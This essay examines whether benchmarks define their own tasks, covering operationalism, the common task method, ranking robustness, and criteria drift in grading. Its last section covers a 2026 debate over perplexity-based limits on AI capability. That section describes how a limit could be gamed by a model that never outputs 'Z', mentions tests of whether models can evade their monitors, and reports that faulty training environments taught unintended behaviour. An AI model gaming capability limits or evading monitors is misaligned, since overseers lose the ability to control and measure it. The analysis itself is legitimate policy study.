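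The argument that a benchmark defines its own task has a precedent in psychology. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) quotes a 1923 article in which the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". By the same reasoning, image classification is whatever ImageNet scores measure, so it makes no sense to ask whether ImageNet measures it well.

The view is attractive because it ends arguments. People with different definitions can still run the same test and get the same number. Researchers have disagreed about entailment since 2005, and Brock mentions that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of them quite the same. If readers can't agree on how to apply a description, it is fair to ask what the description adds.

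The standard objection to defining a quantity by the procedure that measures it is that two procedures could then never measure the same thing. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, each with a scale that runs evenly from melting ice to boiling water, agree at both ends but differ by several degrees in the middle. If temperature is whatever a thermometer shows, they measure two kinds of temperature and neither is wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists thought at least one was wrong. They compared fluids to find out which was more reliable, and Lord Kelvin eventually defined temperature in a way that doesn't depend on any fluid.

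Bridgman accepted this consequence. He held that a ruler and a surveyor's telescope give two concepts of length, which strictly should have two names, although people may use one name for convenience while the results agree. The objection therefore shows a drawback of operationalism, that it requires a separate concept for each way of measuring, rather than a contradiction in it.

If a task were defined by its dataset and metric, ImageNet and its rebuilt test set would be two different tasks. The drop in accuracy between them would need no explanation, and nobody would have looked for the difference in how people selected the images. The domestic ferrets in the "black-footed ferret" class would be correctly labeled by definition. OpenAI could not have called a programming test unfair for rejecting a working solution. People who maintain benchmarks regularly correct faults like these, and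 in doing so they assume that a benchmark can misrepresent its task.

An operationalist can reply that they are only replacing one procedure with a more useful one. This seems reasonable, but someone still has to say what the new procedure is more useful for, and that explanation is already most of a task description.

Boring's position was milder than the slogan. He called his definition narrow and defended it as a "point of departure" that later research could extend. Starting from a measurement is reasonable if people remember that the definition is provisional.

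### What shared benchmarks achieved

The second argument is historical. In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition as wishful work that produced little reliable knowledge, and American funding for both dried up for years. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, funding returned in the mid-1980s after Charles Wayne, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, won support for new projects by making their results hard to fake. Every team got the same training data, and a neutral body, the US standards institute NIST, withheld the test data and scored every system with the same program.

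Liberman calls this the *common task method*. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho describes its three parts: a public training dataset, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee that automatically scores their entries on hidden data. Donoho calls the method machine learning's "secret sauce" and thinks it explains much of the field's success.

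In speech recognition, the usual metric was the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system mistook for other words, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number actually spoken. On recorded telephone conversations, a good IBM system had an error rate of about 43% in 1995. By 2016 Microsoft had reached 5.9%, about the same as professional transcribers. The error rate fell by an average of roughly 9% a year, which means removing about one mistake in eleven each year. Nobody would notice such a small improvement in a demonstration, but a shared test can detect it, and these improvements add up over twenty years. ImageNet provided a similar shared test for computer vision.

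The speech projects did not require a theory of what it is to understand speech, so perhaps the description of a task matters less than having everyone work on the same one. This argument has merit, but the projects are better evidence for writing the task down and then sharing it than for leaving it to the data. By Liberman's account, each project began with a detailed evaluation plan, which the organisers wrote in consultation with researchers and published before anything else. Transcription is also unusually easy to describe, since people mostly agree on which words someone said. Even so, the scoring rules had to cover whether "um" counts as a word and whether "gonna" matches "going to".

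ImageNet is a harder case for anyone who wants careful definitions, because it led to a great deal of research progress even though many of its classes were poorly defined.

### When a ranking is enough

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who also worked on LAIONet, explains this by arguing that a benchmark's main purpose is to rank models. Scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often does, and researchers can make progress if they know which of two methods is better.

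A ranking of models can stay the same even when the labels or the metric are quite sloppy. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a model that is right 80% of the time will score about 72%, and a model that is right 70% of the time will score about 63%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher. ImageNet's official metric, which allowed five guesses per image, was also crude. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives the example of a photograph of a dog sitting on a street. A model that guesses two breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign could be marked wrong, though every guess is plausible. The paper nevertheless finds that ImageNet rankings are largely the same under several ways of counting correct answers, while the finer differences between models depend more on the metric.

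Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt tested the argument by building a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in scale but differs in most other ways. It has different classes, and its pictures were chosen from the web by their captions, without people checking each one. They then trained six well-known learning algorithms from scratch on the new data, each of which had advanced the state of the art on ImageNet. The algorithms ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next. Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so this match is very unlikely to be luck. Recht and colleagues had also found nearly the same order on their rebuilt ImageNet, with a few close neighbours in the ranking swapping places.

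This result means that a researcher in 2015 who picked a design by its ImageNet score was not being misled by ImageNet's odd classes. However, the six algorithms span years of progress, and it is easier to preserve the order of methods that are far apart. The experiment also retrained every algorithm on the new data, so it ranks ways of learning. Someone who downloads a finished model needs a ranking of finished models, and the evidence for those is less favorable. *LOVM* (2023) tried to predict which ready-made vision models would do best on a range of datasets. Ranking them by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every dataset, so it missed the changes in order that occurred. Rankings that also used a text description of the new task correlated with the true ones.

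Rankings also go wrong when an error favours one competitor, as ImageNet's wrong labels favour classifiers trained on them.

A correct ranking is enough for a researcher deciding which of two methods to develop, or for a buyer choosing between two products at the same price. It is not enough when the decision also depends on something that isn't on the leaderboard. If the better of two transcription services costs 10p more per page, and correcting an error costs £5, the better service is worth the money only if it prevents more than one error in every 50 pages. The buyer therefore needs to know how much the error rates differ on pages like their own. A hospital deciding whether to use a system at all has to compare it with its present staff, who aren't in the ranking.

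The Netflix Prize shows that the system with the best score on a task may not be worth using. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team that could improve its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%. Donoho counts the prize among the successes of the common task method, and the winners did have the best predictions. But Netflix never put the full winning system into service, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work.

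### Criteria that change during grading

The third argument is that people don't yet have the criteria that the description is supposed to contain, and form them by looking at outputs. This claim is stronger than the complaint that nobody can write a complete description.

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), which introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build programs to grade a language model's answers. EvalGen suggests criteria and generates several possible graders for each one, either as short programs or as instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of answers by hand, and EvalGen keeps the graders whose results best match the developer's.

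This assumes that the developer's grades follow from stable criteria. In a study with nine practitioners, they often didn't. People needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them beforehand. A developer might ask for "a short summary" and realize only after reading twenty summaries that they dislike ones that open with "This document discusses".

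Nine people is a small sample, but experience with annotation, such as the ReImageNet team's, supports the same conclusion. The OntoNotes project, which built a large collection of annotated text in the 2000s, made revision part of its procedure. Two annotators marked the sense of a word in each of 50 sentences. If they agreed less than 90% of the time, a linguist rewrote the definitions of the senses and the annotators tried again.

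OntoNotes also suggests that developers can define a task first and still revise the definition later. Its linguists did this, and they could tell what to change because they could compare disagreements over labels with the written definitions. This works provided that developers record each version and recheck the old labels.

Suppose the clinic's nurses have labelled 400 messages when the developers add the rule about medicines running out. If 30 of those messages concern prescriptions, the nurses need to recheck those 30 and might change 12 labels. Without the recheck, the labels would follow two different rules, and a system that applied the final rule perfectly would lose three percentage points of accuracy on the first 400 messages. If the nurses had worked from an unwritten sense of urgency, nobody could tell which messages the change affected, so the nurses would have to recheck all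 400.

It can be hard to tell whether a grader has learned something or has merely become tired or lenient. One check is to mix some early outputs into the later ones without telling the grader. If the grades of those early outputs change, the changes are probably improvements if the new wording of the criteria explains them, but if it doesn't, the criteria are drifting unnoticed.

The argument is harder to answer when developers base the criteria on one model's outputs and then use them to compare several models. The developer who grew tired of "This document discusses" has written a rule against one model's habit. Another model may have a worse habit, such as leaving out dates, that no rule covers because nobody was reading its summaries. Developers can reduce this bias by looking at outputs from every model before they finalize the criteria, and then grading fresh outputs. A model released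 next year may still have a new kind of fault. Developers will then have to revise the criteria, and they can compare the new model with earlier ones only if they kept the old outputs and can grade them again.

### A limit measured in perplexity

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 tests all of this on a larger question, which is how to limit the capability of AI systems. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed *perplexity* as a shared yardstick. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

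perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss* that developers minimise in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says that he doesn't know what they will be and that current tests may not cover them.

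Probably the best argument anyone has made for starting from a measurement is that people can't describe an ability they haven't thought of, but a general measure might still detect it as it emerges.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", which is close to Boring's view. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

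Two models can predict a text equally well but get different perplexities because their software splits it into tokens differently. Suppose both give a short text a total probability of 1/4,096. If the first model's software splits the text into 6 tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the second's splits it into 12, its perplexity is 2, which looks much better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. The labs also use different test texts, but a third party could score everyone on the same ones. Recognizing either change as a correction requires some idea of what perplexity is supposed to measure.

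Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

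| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Perplexity therefore fails here even by Hardt's standard, because it puts two models in the wrong order. Even a correct order would not be enough for a limit, which has to guarantee that a permitted model is not too capable. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a minimum for capability but no maximum.

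Kaplan's table compares perplexity with an index, and the disagreement between them is hard to blame on the index. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Anyone who used both would have noticed a difference. The graph does show rapid improvement since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may follow capability more closely from now on.

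Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, the capability score at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the score of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models gained 10 points in a year, models held at the same perplexity would still have gained about 5. A limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result transfers to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit pushed companies to put more effort into everything except pretraining.

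Kaplan thinks another drawback is that reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The remaining drawback is that a company could easily make its loss figure worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token that contains one, so a single Z in the test text makes the probability of the whole text zero and the perplexity infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, yet it would comply with any lower limit on perplexity.

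This is obviously cheating, but an operationalist has no grounds to object, because the model is infinitely bad by the measuring procedure alone. Larsen and colleagues add that subtler cases might be unclear, such as a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once instead of the next one. To decide such a case, an auditor would have to ask what the limit is for.

Kaplan comes closer to stating that with three alternatives: an overall capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two target particular dangers, so they could miss one that nobody has identified, which is why Pachocki wanted a general measure. The two positions are also closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and listed advances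 outside pretraining among the difficulties, while Kaplan wants labs to keep sharing their loss figures.

Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit, although they prefer other ways of slowing development. They expect that people would notice the worst gaming and could then amend the standard, if a reasonable third party were in charge of it.
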